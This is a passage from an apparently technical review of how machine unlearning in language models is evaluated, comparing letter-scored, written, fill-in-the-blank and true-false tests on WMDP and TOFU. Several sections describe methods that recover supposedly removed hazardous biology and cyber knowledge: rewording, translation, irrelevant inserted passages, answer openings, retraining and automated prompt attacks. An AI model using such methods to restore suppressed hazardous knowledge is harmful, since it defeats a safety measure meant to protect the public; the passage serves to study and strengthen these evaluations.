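Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, changed between CHOOSE, OPTION and GENERATE. A developer could therefore prefer a different method depending on whether they scored only the models' letter choices or read the same models' written answers.

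Which ranking matters depends on the purpose of the unlearning. Someone looking for help with a weapon would probably ask in their own words, without supplying four options, so GENERATE is closest to that situation. A developer who wants to know whether any knowledge remains should give more weight to whichever format recovers the most, as long as the test doesn't supply the answers. A method could do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

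### A fifth option

CHOOSE and OPTION force a model to pick one of the answers on offer. The five-option test in *Leak@$k$*, described earlier, also let models choose "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The base model chose this option on 12.4% of the biology questions, the RMU model on 62.5% and the NPO model on 94.2%.

With only four options, the models would have had to answer every question, and this difference would have disappeared. The NPO model chose the new option on nearly all the questions, while a model picking at random among five options would choose it only 20% of the time. Its behaviour is therefore highly consistent, even though a score near 25% suggests random guessing. Unlearning seems to have made all the biology answers less probable compared with an ordinary English sentence, and a test that only compares biology answers with each other can't detect this.

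This is useful to know, but it is weak evidence about whether the facts are gone. In the beekeeping example used to explain answer-text scoring, the unlearned model's average log probability per token was −1.75 for "cool smoke", well ahead of −2.56 for the next best answer. If "Sorry, I don't know the answer" scored −1.50, the five-option test would count the model as not knowing, while the four-option version would count it as right. Under letter scoring, the same model chose D, chalk. The three tests would give different results even though the model's preference for smoke over the other answers never changed.

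Four-option scoring can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. If a model has lost a fact, one of the four answers will still rank first, and sometimes it will be the right one. A fifth option lets the model avoid guessing. The base model's 12.4% may partly reflect real uncertainty, because even the base models in Li and colleagues' tests got at least a quarter of the biology questions wrong.

Two additions would make the test easier to interpret. The first is to report how often the correct answer still ranks highest among the original four options when "I don't know" ranks first overall. This needs no new experiment, because the model has already assigned a probability to every option. The second is to replace "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "Sorry, the shop is closed on Sundays". If the NPO model chose that sentence almost as often, its 94.2% would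 mostly reflect a general shift away from biology text. If it rarely chose the irrelevant sentence but kept choosing "I don't know", the case for something like an admission of ignorance would be stronger. That still wouldn't prove that the fact is missing, because a model can learn to prefer "I don't know" whenever biology comes up.

The NPO model's written answers were often gibberish, which is a reason to suspect a general shift. A model that had learned to decline biology questions would probably write a refusal instead. To choose a sentence from a list, a model only has to give it a higher probability than the other options, and it may give a still higher probability to text that isn't on the list.

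The same limit applies to the 14 models in Shone and Dunlap's study. They usually rank the correct answer above three wrong ones, which is good evidence that some of the knowledge survives, especially where repairs bring out more of it. But to answer an ordinary question correctly, a model must also rank the correct answer above refusals, nonsense and everything else it could write.

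## Does the forgetting depend on the wording of the question?

A model that has lost a fact should fail on every version of a question about it. Researchers have tested this by changing the wording, the template or the order of the options while keeping the task the same. Some unlearning methods still keep accuracy low after these changes, while others let much of it return. But a few of the largest recoveries mainly reflect changes in how often the model replies with a letter at all.

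### Supplying the start of the answer

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) started with a small chat model that had learned about all 200 of TOFU's invented authors and made it forget ten. Their test questions asked for an author's full name. One question asks who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and its training answer repeats the place and date before ending with the name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. As unlearning went on, the model stopped producing the names.

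The researchers then added the opening words of the answer to the prompt, stopping just before the name. The model gave the exact full name for about 90% of the questions. With only ten forgotten authors, that is probably about nine names, but the result is hard to explain unless the model had retained them. The opening words only repeat details from the question, and a model that had never seen these authors could hardly guess a full name. When the researchers used more varied questions for unlearning, the model eventually gave no names after the same opening words, so the words themselves don't reveal the names.

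The probability of a complete answer is a product of two parts:

P(answer | question) = P(opening | question) × P(name | question, opening)

Unlearning can make the whole answer improbable by reducing either part. Suppose the developer who wants a model to forget beekeeping trains it against the sentence "Beekeepers calm a hive with cool smoke", with these invented probabilities:

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
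|---|---|---|
| "Beekeepers calm a hive with" | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| "cool smoke", given that opening | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Whole sentence | 0.81 | 0.008 |

The sentence is now about a hundred times less probable, and almost all of the drop comes from its opening. If someone asks the question normally, the model starts a different sentence and may never mention smoke, but it mentions smoke again when the prompt supplies the opening.

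Yoon and colleagues attribute this imbalance to repetition. TOFU's questions and answers follow the same patterns for many authors, but each name belongs to only one author, so the training updates concentrate on the patterns. During unlearning, the average loss (the negative log probability) on the repeated words rose relative to the loss on the names. Both losses could be high, so that ratio alone wouldn't show that the model retained the names, but the experiment with the opening words tests this directly.

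Retraining gave a similar result. In one comparison, the researchers retrained an unlearned model on questions that asked for the names of other authors and were worded like the test questions. After 23 steps, the model gave 80% of the forgotten names. Retraining on other questions about the forgotten authors recovered none, even though that material contained their names. The comparison may exaggerate the role of wording, because these other questions give a name and ask for a birthplace, while the test does the reverse. Language models that learn a fact in one direction often fail to recall it in the other.

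Yoon and colleagues also made a model forget a biochemistry article, then retrained it on copies of the article's sentences with nonsense in place of the answers. This restored almost all of the lost performance and worked better than retraining on nonsense questions worded like the test. The wording of the unlearning data therefore seems to matter more than the wording of the test. But the copies kept the abbreviation for the enzyme the article was about, so they shared some of its subject matter as well as its wording.

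### Replies without a letter

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) had already found large effects from changing the prompt. They tested RMU and LLMU (a form of gradient ascent with an extra term to protect other knowledge) by rewording WMDP questions, translating them, or putting worked examples from other subjects before them. They report that accuracy rose by 1,750% in one case.

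That figure needs some unpacking, because the researchers counted any reply without a letter as wrong. Accuracy under this rule is

accuracy = valid-letter rate × accuracy of the replies with a letter

where the valid-letter rate is the share of replies that consist of one of the allowed letters. Dividing their accuracies gives the valid-letter rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after LLMU:

| Test | Prompt | Accuracy | Valid-letter rate | Accuracy of replies with a letter |
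|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Standard | 1.0% | 2% | 51.4% |
| Cybersecurity | Most effective change | 17.8% | 38% | 46.8% |
| Biology | Standard | 3.0% | 5% | 59.4% |
| Biology | Most effective change | 37.4% | 77% | 48.6% |

The 1,750% is the rise in cybersecurity accuracy from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose because the change made the model give a letter more often. When it gave one, it was about as accurate as the base model (46.6%) both before and after the change, so its knowledge was already visible in the few replies that contained a letter under the standard prompt. There were only about 39 of these, however, and they may have come from easier questions.

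The biology result is stronger evidence that knowledge survived, because 37.4% accuracy is well above guessing even though every reply without a letter counts as wrong.

The way Doshi and Cooper Stickland chose their models probably made answers without a letter more common. They took one model from Li and colleagues. For each of the others, they looked for a saved version that scored below 20% on the forget-set questions. A model that knew nothing but always gave a letter would score about 25% and usually fail this requirement, while a model that often gave no letter could easily meet it.

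RMU held up better on WMDP. For the Llama version, no change to the prompt raised accuracy among replies that gave a letter to 35%, the researchers' threshold for a useful recovery. RMU did less well when they used it to remove general biology, with Wikipedia articles as the forget set. Adding worked examples about law, which contained no biology and so couldn't have supplied the answers, raised overall accuracy from 13.6% to 37.6%. The share of replies with a valid letter rose from about 40% to 89%, and accuracy among those replies rose from 34.2% to 42.4%.

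### Forcing the model to choose

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* separates the two parts of accuracy more carefully. The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, in their original wording and many altered versions. They recorded the model's reply and its answer under letter scoring.

The base model, Zephyr-7B, answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. After RMU, it answered only 37% of the original questions with a valid letter, and about 39% of those answers were correct. For the remaining questions, the researchers took the highest-ranked letter, which was correct 25.2% of the time, no better than guessing.

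The missing letters therefore explain only part of RMU's low score. Accuracy is 14.3% when they are counted as wrong and 30.2% when the model is forced to choose a letter, which is still 36 points below the base model. The unlearned model seems to have kept some knowledge on the questions it did answer with a letter. If the base model does as well on those questions as on the rest, the unlearned model kept about a third of the base model's advantage over guessing.

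Rewording the questions changed how often the RMU model answered with a letter much more than it changed which letter ranked highest. Across the altered versions, the valid-letter rate ranged from 23% to 52%, while forced-choice accuracy stayed between 27% and 33%. A researcher who counted missing letters as wrong could easily mistake a rise in the valid-letter rate for a recovery of knowledge.

The paper concludes that the answer format is unlikely to conceal knowledge that unlearned models retain, because accuracy is similar whether the models write a reply or are forced to choose a letter. The results support a narrow version of this claim, which is that when the RMU model ranks some other token first, the correct letter is not usually second.

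But both measurements depend on letters, so if symbol binding fails, both will be wrong and still agree. The researchers also trained linear probes on the RMU model's activations and found no meaningful information about the answers. This makes a problem limited to letters less likely for RMU, though it doesn't rule out disruption that also keeps a probe from detecting the answer.

### When irrelevant text brings the answers back

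For ELM, by contrast, the paper reports that about 90% of replies were valid letters, although this is only a rough guide because the detailed figures for the original questions are inconsistent. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to around 30%, and missing letters can't explain most of that fall because the model usually gave a letter.

Rewording the questions hardly raised accuracy. The Zephyr version of ELM scored between 28% and 33% when the researchers turned the questions into conversations or poems, simplified their vocabulary or translated them. But adding one passage of irrelevant text to the prompt raised accuracy to 57.3%, which restored more than three-quarters of the base model's advantage over guessing. Two other irrelevant passages raised it only to about 39%.

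The passage contained no biology, so the answers must have come from the model. The linear probes also became much more accurate when the passage was present, which suggests that it interfered with the suppression inside the model and didn't just change the reply. The effect also appeared in ELM versions of three other base models, where accuracy with the passage was between 47% and 59%. ELM would have passed a test that only reworded the questions, even though most of the tested knowledge was still there.

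Most of the other methods stayed close to their original scores. Three of these, including RMU, also preserved most of the model's general ability. Four others, including TAR, produced models that did worse on a short version of MMLU, so some of their stability may come from broader damage. That test has only 100 questions, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, subjected unlearned models to a harsher set of tests. They added text and worked examples of varying relevance, and used automated attacks that search for prompts that recover the answers. For each model, they reported the highest accuracy that any of these produced. They also wrote 100 safe questions on topics close to the hazardous ones. These are their biology results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent:

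| Model | Standard questions | Highest accuracy under the tests | Safe questions on nearby topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.1 | – | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 29 |

RMU and SimNPO score almost the same on the standard questions, but SimNPO's accuracy more than doubled under the tests, while RMU's hardly changed. Taking the highest of many scores overstates accuracy somewhat by chance, and some of the worked examples came from the forget-set questions. Neither problem is likely to explain SimNPO's 34-point rise, especially since the same tests had so little effect on RMU.

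RMU's stability in this model came with large losses elsewhere. Accuracy on safe questions about nearby topics fell from 100% to 26%, and the MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 40.2%. General damage can't fully explain the stability, because the Zephyr version kept nearly all of its MMLU score and its accuracy under the tests still rose only from 31.7% to 36.4%. However, the Zephyr version's accuracy on the safe nearby questions also fell, from 98% to 47%.

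Added material can also come from the retain set. Yoon and colleagues cite work, including that of Thaker and colleagues, that examined overlap between forget-set and retain-set questions and found that unlearned models still leaked forgotten information. This change is less artificial than adding irrelevant text, because a real user may well ask about a harmless subject and a forgotten one in the same message.

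### A classifier that learned the template

Embedding-corrupted prompts, Liu and colleagues' method, makes the dependence on wording easier to see because it doesn't change the model's weights. A separate classifier decides whether a prompt concerns the forget set. If it does, the method corrupts the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens before the model processes them. The model still has all its knowledge, so it appears to forget only when the classifier recognises the subject.

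Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on questions in the same template as the evaluation, so it may rely partly on the template. A score near chance in that template is therefore weak evidence about questions in other forms. It would help to know how often the classifier misses forget-set questions in unfamiliar wording and how often it flags harmless questions in the familiar template. If both error rates were low, the classifier would be responding to the subject.

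### Changing the order of the options

The five-option test in *Leak@$k$* left open whether an unlearned model that chooses "I don't know" is admitting ignorance. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran two controls on a lettered version of this test. In the first, they replaced the text of the fifth option with an irrelevant remark about the weather in California. Models unlearned with methods related to gradient ascent, including NPO, chose the remark about as often as they had chosen "I don't know".

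The researchers then moved the special option randomly among the five positions. The NPO model now chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather remark 17.7%. For SimNPO, the figures were 20.8% and 19.9%. A model that always picks E would choose the special option about 20% of the time, because the option would be at E that often. The earlier preference was therefore mostly for the last position or its letter.

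This is good evidence for the standing letter preference, b(k), in the toy model of letter scoring. It doesn't fully explain the 94.2% in *Leak@$k$*, because that test had no answer letters.

Gu and colleagues also made minor changes to the prompt's format and measured how much the rate of choosing "I don't know" varied. The standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points for the base model and 12.1 for RMU, which means that RMU's highest and lowest rates were at least 17 points apart. When the researchers trained the RMU model further to say "I don't know", the standard deviation rose to 22.7.

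These numbers measure how consistently a model abstains, and a model could abstain inconsistently while still ranking the other four options the same way. They fit the earlier finding that rewording changed how often the RMU model gave a letter but had little effect on its accuracy when it was forced to choose. A developer who tested only one format could find a high or low abstention rate largely by chance.

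### Rewording questions about invented authors

In November 2026, Microsoft Research publicised another study of changed questions, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in a blog post titled *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. The study tested NPO, SimNPO, RMU and a related method, AltPO, on 40 questions about two TOFU authors. Three of the four methods scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a standard measure that compares an unlearned model with one trained only on the retain set.

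A second language model then rewrote the questions and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. Direct versions of the questions recovered 77.5 to 82.5% of the answers, depending on the method, and hypothetical versions recovered 77.5 to 85%. Multiple-choice versions recovered 45 to 70%. The base model averaged 87.5% across all kinds of prompt.

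These rates suggest that unlearning had very little effect, but they are hard to interpret. The direct version mostly repeats the original question and adds a request for a full factual answer. If such a small change recovers about 80% of the answers, the models may have been answering the original questions all along, or the scoring may be too generous. Gupta and colleagues give no score on this measure for the unchanged questions, so the effect of rewording is unclear.

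They also give no score for a model that was not trained on data about the authors. Such a model could guess some of the answers, such as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti (Kuwait City), which is one of the paper's main examples. The automatic scoring would sometimes reward wrong guesses too. One of the researchers checked ten of its decisions by hand and found seven correct. Two of the three errors counted wrong answers as recoveries, including a reply that gave the wrong occupations for both of an author's parents.

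Some individual replies are more convincing evidence than the overall rates. One named the literary prize that an invented author had won, and others repeated long training answers almost word for word. Guessing can't plausibly explain these replies, so at least some of the facts survived unlearning.

Translated questions seemed to recover much less. Of 1,116 replies, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks, but this test used word overlap with a reference answer instead of the scoring model. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly. The leak rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in another script would share almost no words with them and would count as forgotten.

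## Does forgetting carry over to fill-in-the-blank, true-false and open-ended questions?

Fill-in-the-blank, true-false and open-ended questions change the task as well as the wording, so they are a harder test of whether a model has forgotten a fact or only stopped answering one kind of question about it. Whether forgetting carries over depends heavily on the unlearning data. Training against plain text tends to lower accuracy on open-ended and fill-in-the-blank questions by similar amounts, while training on question-answer pairs often has much less effect on other formats.

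### One fact in four formats

Here is the beekeeping fact in each format:

| Format | Question | What the model must do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered | What do beekeepers use to calm a hive? A. vinegar, B. cool smoke, C. salt water, D. chalk | Prefer the right option and give its letter | 25% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | Beekeepers calm a hive with ____. | Supply the missing words | Near zero |
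| True-false pair | Beekeepers calm a hive with cool smoke. / Beekeepers calm a hive with salt water. | Judge each statement and reply "true" or "false" | 50% on each, 25% on both |
| Open-ended | How do beekeepers calm a hive? | Write an answer that contains the fact | Near zero |

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it and give its letter. A fill-in-the-blank question leaves out the answer but supplies the rest of the sentence, and Yoon and colleagues' experiment with opening words showed how much that can help.

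An open-ended question offers no such help. The model has to start an answer, keep it coherent and include the fact. Someone then has to decide whether the reply is correct. Counting the words it shares with a reference answer is unreliable, because a wrong reply often repeats words from the question. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a language model grades the replies instead and is told to consider what the unlearned model actually contributed.

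### Unlearning from questions and from plain text

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) compared formats in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, using facts about 200 famous people, such as the novelist Stephen King. Models already know about these people from their original training. The paper's benchmark, ORT, has simple, fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions, and a task where the model must spell out its answer one character at a time.

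They tested four unlearning methods on two models. Rejection tuning (RT) trains the model to answer questions about the person with a reply such as "I don't know". Direct preference optimization (DPO) also makes a refusal more probable, while making the model's original answer less probable. Both train on question-answer pairs. The other two methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), train the model to make ordinary text about the person less probable.

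The table shows how far each method lowered the average probability of the correct answer, as a percentage of the base model's figure:

| Model and method | Simple question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, RT | 58.1 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 19.2 |
| Llama3-8B, DPO | 48.9 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama3-8B, gradient ascent | 42.5 | 49.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama3-8B, NPO | 46.8 | 53.4 | 19.6 | 17.3 |
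| Mistral-7B, RT | 33.1 | 24.5 | 11.4 | −3.2 (a rise) |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 36.2 | 38.1 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 42.5 | 41.2 | 3.0 | 54.8 |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 53.1 | 55.2 | 3.5 | 79.5 |

On Llama, RT and DPO were much less effective on fill-in-the-blank questions than on simple questions, and they had almost no effect on multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO were about as effective on fill-in-the-blank questions as on simple ones in both models. Every method had a much smaller effect on multiple choice than on simple questions.

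Some of that gap is unavoidable. A model that knew nothing would still give the right letter an average probability of about 25%, so Llama's 71.5% could fall by at most 65%. If we count only the part above 25%, gradient ascent removed 31% of it on Llama, not far below its 42.5% on simple questions. But guessing can't explain why RT removed only 9% on Llama, or why gradient ascent removed only 5% on Mistral.

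Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to the tokens in the training data. Gradient ascent may make "1947" less probable in text about King's birth, but it never makes the letter A less probable, so the model can still choose A when 1947 is beside it. They designed the multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions to cover the same knowledge, and treat the format as the only difference. However, a multiple-choice question both asks for a letter and displays the answer, and recognising an answer is usually easier than recalling it. A researcher could separate the two explanations by showing the same options and asking the model to write out its choice instead of the letter.

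The spelling task gives the token explanation mixed support. Its answers are the same as those to the simple questions, but the model has to use different tokens to spell them out. On Llama, gradient ascent lowered the spelled-out answers by only 14.6%, as the explanation predicts. On Mistral, NPO lowered them by 79.5%, more than in any other format, but it also lowered spelled-out answers about people in the retain set by 71.6%, so the model had mostly lost the ability to spell out answers. Ye and colleagues' method, which redirects the model from one person to another, also had its smallest effect on multiple choice, even though it doesn't train against any answer tokens.

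RT also damaged answers about people in the retain set, whom the model was not supposed to forget. On Llama, it lowered scores on simple questions by 58.1% for the people to be forgotten and by 48.1% for other people, so most of its apparent forgetting was a general habit of refusing questions. RT and DPO barely changed scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, another multiple-choice test, but clearly lowered them on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage. Gradient ascent and NPO were more selective on Llama, where they lowered scores on simple questions about other people by 8.4% and 6.4%.

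All these figures are probabilities, so they don't show how many answers the models got wrong. Gradient ascent on Llama, for example, lowered the average probability of the missing words from 77% to 40%, but those words may still be the most likely ones for many questions.

### TOFU facts in other formats

In an earlier study, *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024) rewrote TOFU's questions about invented authors in several formats. They trained Llama2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on TOFU's original open-ended questions, then used questions in the same format to make the models unlearn some of the invented authors. The study has the advantage of a baseline for each format, the scores of the original models, which had never learned about these authors.

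Besides multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions, the researchers wrote analogy, odd-one-out and comprehension questions. In the analogies, the model must match an author to a fact by following examples about other authors. Each odd-one-out question has one option from the forget set and the rest from the retain set, or the reverse. The comprehension questions include a passage containing the answer, so they test whether the model can still read and respond.

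These are Llama2's forget-set scores before it learned about the authors, after it learned, and after 24 steps of gradient difference, a version of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set:

| Format | Never taught | Taught | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended (word overlap) | 0.403 | 0.926 | 0.402 |
| Fill-in-the-blank (probability per token) | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Multiple choice, four options | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.595 |
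| Multiple choice, two options | 0.720 | 0.810 | 0.755 |
| Analogy | 0.370 | 0.405 | 0.370 |
| Odd-one-out | 0.225 | 0.210 | 0.225 |
| Comprehension, open-ended | 0.417 | 0.566 | 0.513 |

On open-ended questions, the unlearned model scores the same as a model that was never taught about the authors. On fill-in-the-blank questions, it keeps about four-fifths of its gain from teaching. The fill-in-the-blank probabilities are tiny, however, so even the taught model would rarely have supplied the missing words. Phi-1.5 is a better test, because teaching raised its fill-in-the-blank probability from 0.057 to 0.220. After 18 steps of gradient difference, its open-ended score was almost back to the never-taught level, but it kept more than half of its fill-in-the-blank gain.

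The open-ended forgetting wasn't selective either. After the same 24 steps, Llama2's open-ended score on the retain-set authors had fallen from 0.938 to 0.423, almost the level of a model never trained on them. It could still answer comprehension questions, where the passage contained the fact, so it hadn't simply lost the ability to write. Six steps later, its comprehension score had dropped to 0.171, so a low score on ordinary open-ended questions was weak evidence of what the model remembered. Some of the replies that Joshi and colleagues print consist largely of the word "love", repeated dozens of times.

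The four-option questions are a poor test of forgetting here because they barely detect learning. Llama2 answered 59% correctly before it was taught about the authors, and teaching added only six points, or 12 questions out of 200. Phi-1.5's score fell after teaching, from 68% to 64.5%. The options often contain clues. For example, only one of the four names offered for the author born in Kuwait City ends in "Al-Kuwaiti". The odd-one-out scores stayed slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so they can't be used to measure forgetting. In the sample analogy prompt, the right answer already appears among the worked examples.

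The formats that revealed a surviving fact varied from one fact to another. Joshi and colleagues asked an unlearned Llama2 where Hina Ameen, one of the invented authors, was born. It correctly wrote Karachi in an open-ended answer and chose it from a list, but it filled in the blank with the start of another city's name. When they asked where she had studied geology, it correctly filled in the blank with the University of Cambridge, but it picked the wrong option from the list and wrote "love" when asked for a full answer. Cambridge is an easy guess, but the birthplace example shows that a fill-in-the-blank question can miss a fact that the other formats reveal.

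### Letters and written answers on WMDP

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared multiple-choice and open-ended questions for twelve unlearning methods. They unlearned biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the model on WMDP. For the open-ended version, they put two examples of concise answers before each question so that models wouldn't fail just by misunderstanding the expected format. A separate language model judged whether each reply implied the reference answer.

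The original model gave the right answer in 70% of its replies. The unlearned models gave it in these percentages:

| Approach | Right written answers |
|---|---|
| Lowers the probability of forget-set text | GradDiff 3, NPO 2, SimNPO 0, NPO+SAM 0, NPO+IRM 0 |
| Disrupts the activations | RMU 16, RR 18, RMU+LAT 21, TAR 0 |
| Trains refusals or novice-like text | ELM 38, DPO 24, IDK+AP 7 |

GradDiff stands for gradient difference. NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM are versions of NPO built to withstand later training, and RR and RMU+LAT are variants of RMU. IDK+AP trains the model to refuse some questions while trying to preserve its normal answers to others. Judging with a larger model or with GPT-4o-mini produced much the same pattern, so the differences between methods don't depend on the choice of judge.

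Letter scoring hides some of these differences. In an experiment on compressing models, the uncompressed NPO and RMU versions scored 28% and 27% on the lettered questions, which makes them look equally successful. But the RMU version gave eight times as many correct written answers as the NPO version, so its letter score probably overstates the forgetting.

RMU's 16% may not all come from surviving knowledge, because there is no score for a model that never learned the biology to compare it with. Some WMDP questions also make little sense without their options. Feng and colleagues print one that asks which animal "the study" used to assess chronic renal insufficiency, without saying which study. A model that knew nothing about the study could answer "rats" or "mice" and sometimes be right.

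NPO's 2% is even harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues compared the logits of the four answer letters with those of the tokens each model would write. NPO had given all four letters similarly low logits, and the tokens with much higher logits formed gibberish. For one question whose correct answer was B, letter scoring recorded D, but the model wrote "@nate" five times. Because all four letters were so improbable, the higher score for D doesn't mean that the model rated the answer beside it as correct, and the gibberish doesn't show whether the model still retained the correct answer.

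RMU's logits were closer to the original model's, but the four answer letters ranked in a different order. This fits the finding in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* that forcing an RMU model to choose a letter recovers little accuracy. RMU's written reply to the same question used ordinary English words but made no sense.

Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B:

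| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, lettered | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP, written answers | 28% | 34% |
| MMLU | 72% | 76% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 90% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 14% | 45% |

The NPO model solved none of the maths problems, although its MMLU score was only four points below RMU's. Its written answers were therefore much worse than its multiple-choice results suggested, including on subjects it was supposed to keep. The two methods also differed much less in written biology answers than they did on Llama, so a difference found on one model may not appear on another.

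The three methods that train refusals or novice-like text looked worse than the others under letter scoring, but their written answers varied widely. ELM still gave the right answer in 38% of its replies, and IDK+AP in only 7%. A refusal counts as forgetting in this test, even if the model could have given the answer. Fan and colleagues call DPO the best of the three on written answers, but IDK+AP scores best in their own figures. They rank IDK+AP lowest of the twelve methods once they also count the damage to other abilities.

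### True-false questions and answer bias

True-false questions can still be affected by answer format, because the model has to answer "true" or "false" and may give one more often regardless of the statement. They still seem well suited to testing unlearning, since they require neither a letter nor a long reply.

In surveys, people tend to agree with statements regardless of what they believe, a tendency called acquiescence bias or yes-bias. Language models don't reliably share it. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" to English questions, whether or not "no" meant disagreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong biases in both directions, depending on the model. It reports that these biases persist in current models, including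 reasoning models.

The toy model of letter scoring can be adapted to show why this matters. Let the log-odds that the model replies "true" be

s + b

where s is how strongly the model believes the statement and b is its standing preference for the word "true". Suppose unlearning leaves the beliefs alone but lowers b from 0 to −2:

| Statement | s | P("true") before | P("true") after |
|---|---|---|---|
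| Beekeepers calm a hive with cool smoke. | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Beekeepers calm a hive with salt water. | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Before unlearning, the model correctly judges one statement true and the other false. Afterwards it calls both false. Its accuracy would fall from 100% to zero on a test of only true statements and stay at 100% on a test of only false ones. With both statements, accuracy is 50%, which looks like guessing.

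Comparing the two statements in the pair is a better test, because b is the same for both and cancels out when we subtract their log-odds. The model still gives the statement about smoke a higher probability of "true" than the one about salt water. Researchers can count how often the true statement in a pair gets the higher probability, which would happen about half the time for a model with no relevant knowledge. The comparison assumes that the two statements are equally natural, since odd phrasing may lower the probability of "true" even in a model with no knowledge of bees.

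There is little direct evidence from true-false tests of unlearned models. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) used questions with two possible answers to probe a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, but the probes read the model's activations, not its replies. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a direct test, with yes-no questions about people a model was supposed to forget, such as whether the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau (yes) and whether he was born in Geneva (no).

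Sun and colleagues wanted to detect what they call obfuscation, which hides a fact by adding false or irrelevant ones. A model that has learned to answer "Berlin" when asked where Wattenbach was born might still confirm that he was born in Rantzau. They report that obfuscation methods often fail on yes-no and multiple-choice questions. But only 23 of their yes-no questions contain the right answer, while 522 contain a wrong one, so a score of 50% on those 23 has a standard error of about ten percentage points. A model that always answered "no" would get 522 of the 545 questions right, so the two groups need separate scores, which the study's design provides for.

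Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, used true-false questions on a larger scale. They took claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers, and asked about each claim in true-false, multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and assertion-reason questions. An assertion-reason question asks whether a stated reason supports a stated claim. They split the questions into two sets about the same claims, used one set for unlearning and tested on both.

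In many of the experiments, forgetting barely carried over to the other set. Gradient difference lowered OLMo-3-7B's accuracy from 94.2% to 58.2% on the computer science questions it was trained on, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the other set. Llama-3-8B was an exception. After it unlearned medical claims through NPO with added training on the retain set, its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 26.7% on the trained questions and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the others. General damage may explain some of this carry-over, since the model's MMLU score also fell from 64.8% to 47.3%, but its accuracy on the retain-set questions rose. With the same method, forgetting also carried over between the two sets for retracted claims.

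Paul and colleagues report that simpler formats, including true-false, made forgetting stronger. But their main results combine all four formats, so they don't show how much knowledge a true-false test alone would have detected.

### From letters to written answers

Unlearning that trains only on answer letters can also change what a model writes. Sun and colleagues' own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to give every letter the same probability on questions about a person, while keeping its letter probabilities unchanged for other people. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 93% of open-ended questions about the people it was supposed to forget. In the toy model of letter scoring, breaking the link between options and letters would satisfy the training objective but leave written answers intact, so the training must have changed more than the letter step. However, the researchers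 adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person, so they partly selected for this result.

The strongest evidence of failed transfer is from written answers to multiple-choice letters. In all eight of Ye and colleagues' combinations of model and method, the correct answer became much less probable on simple questions than on multiple-choice ones, and the gap remains after allowing for guessing. A multiple-choice test would have revealed that this forgetting was shallow. Evidence for the reverse, where knowledge survives in written answers after the multiple-choice score has fallen to chance, is narrower and comes mainly from RMU on one Llama model. Forgetting transferred most consistently from plain text to simple and fill-in-the-blank questions. On these, gradient ascent and NPO lowered the probability of the right answer by 41 to 55% on both models, always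 more than they lowered it for questions about other people.

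## When accuracy changes with the format, what does the change prove?

If an unlearned model fails lettered questions but does better when the same facts are tested another way, there are several possible explanations. The most obvious is that the model still has the knowledge. One format may also be harder than the other, so that weakened knowledge is enough only for the easier one. The answer options may contain clues that help a model with no knowledge. The test may supply information through worked examples, an optimised prefix or retraining. Or the questions may cover facts that weren't in the forget set, so the model was never trained to forget them.

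### The retained share

Raw accuracies are hard to compare between formats, because both the base model and a model with no knowledge score differently in each. The retained share corrects for this:

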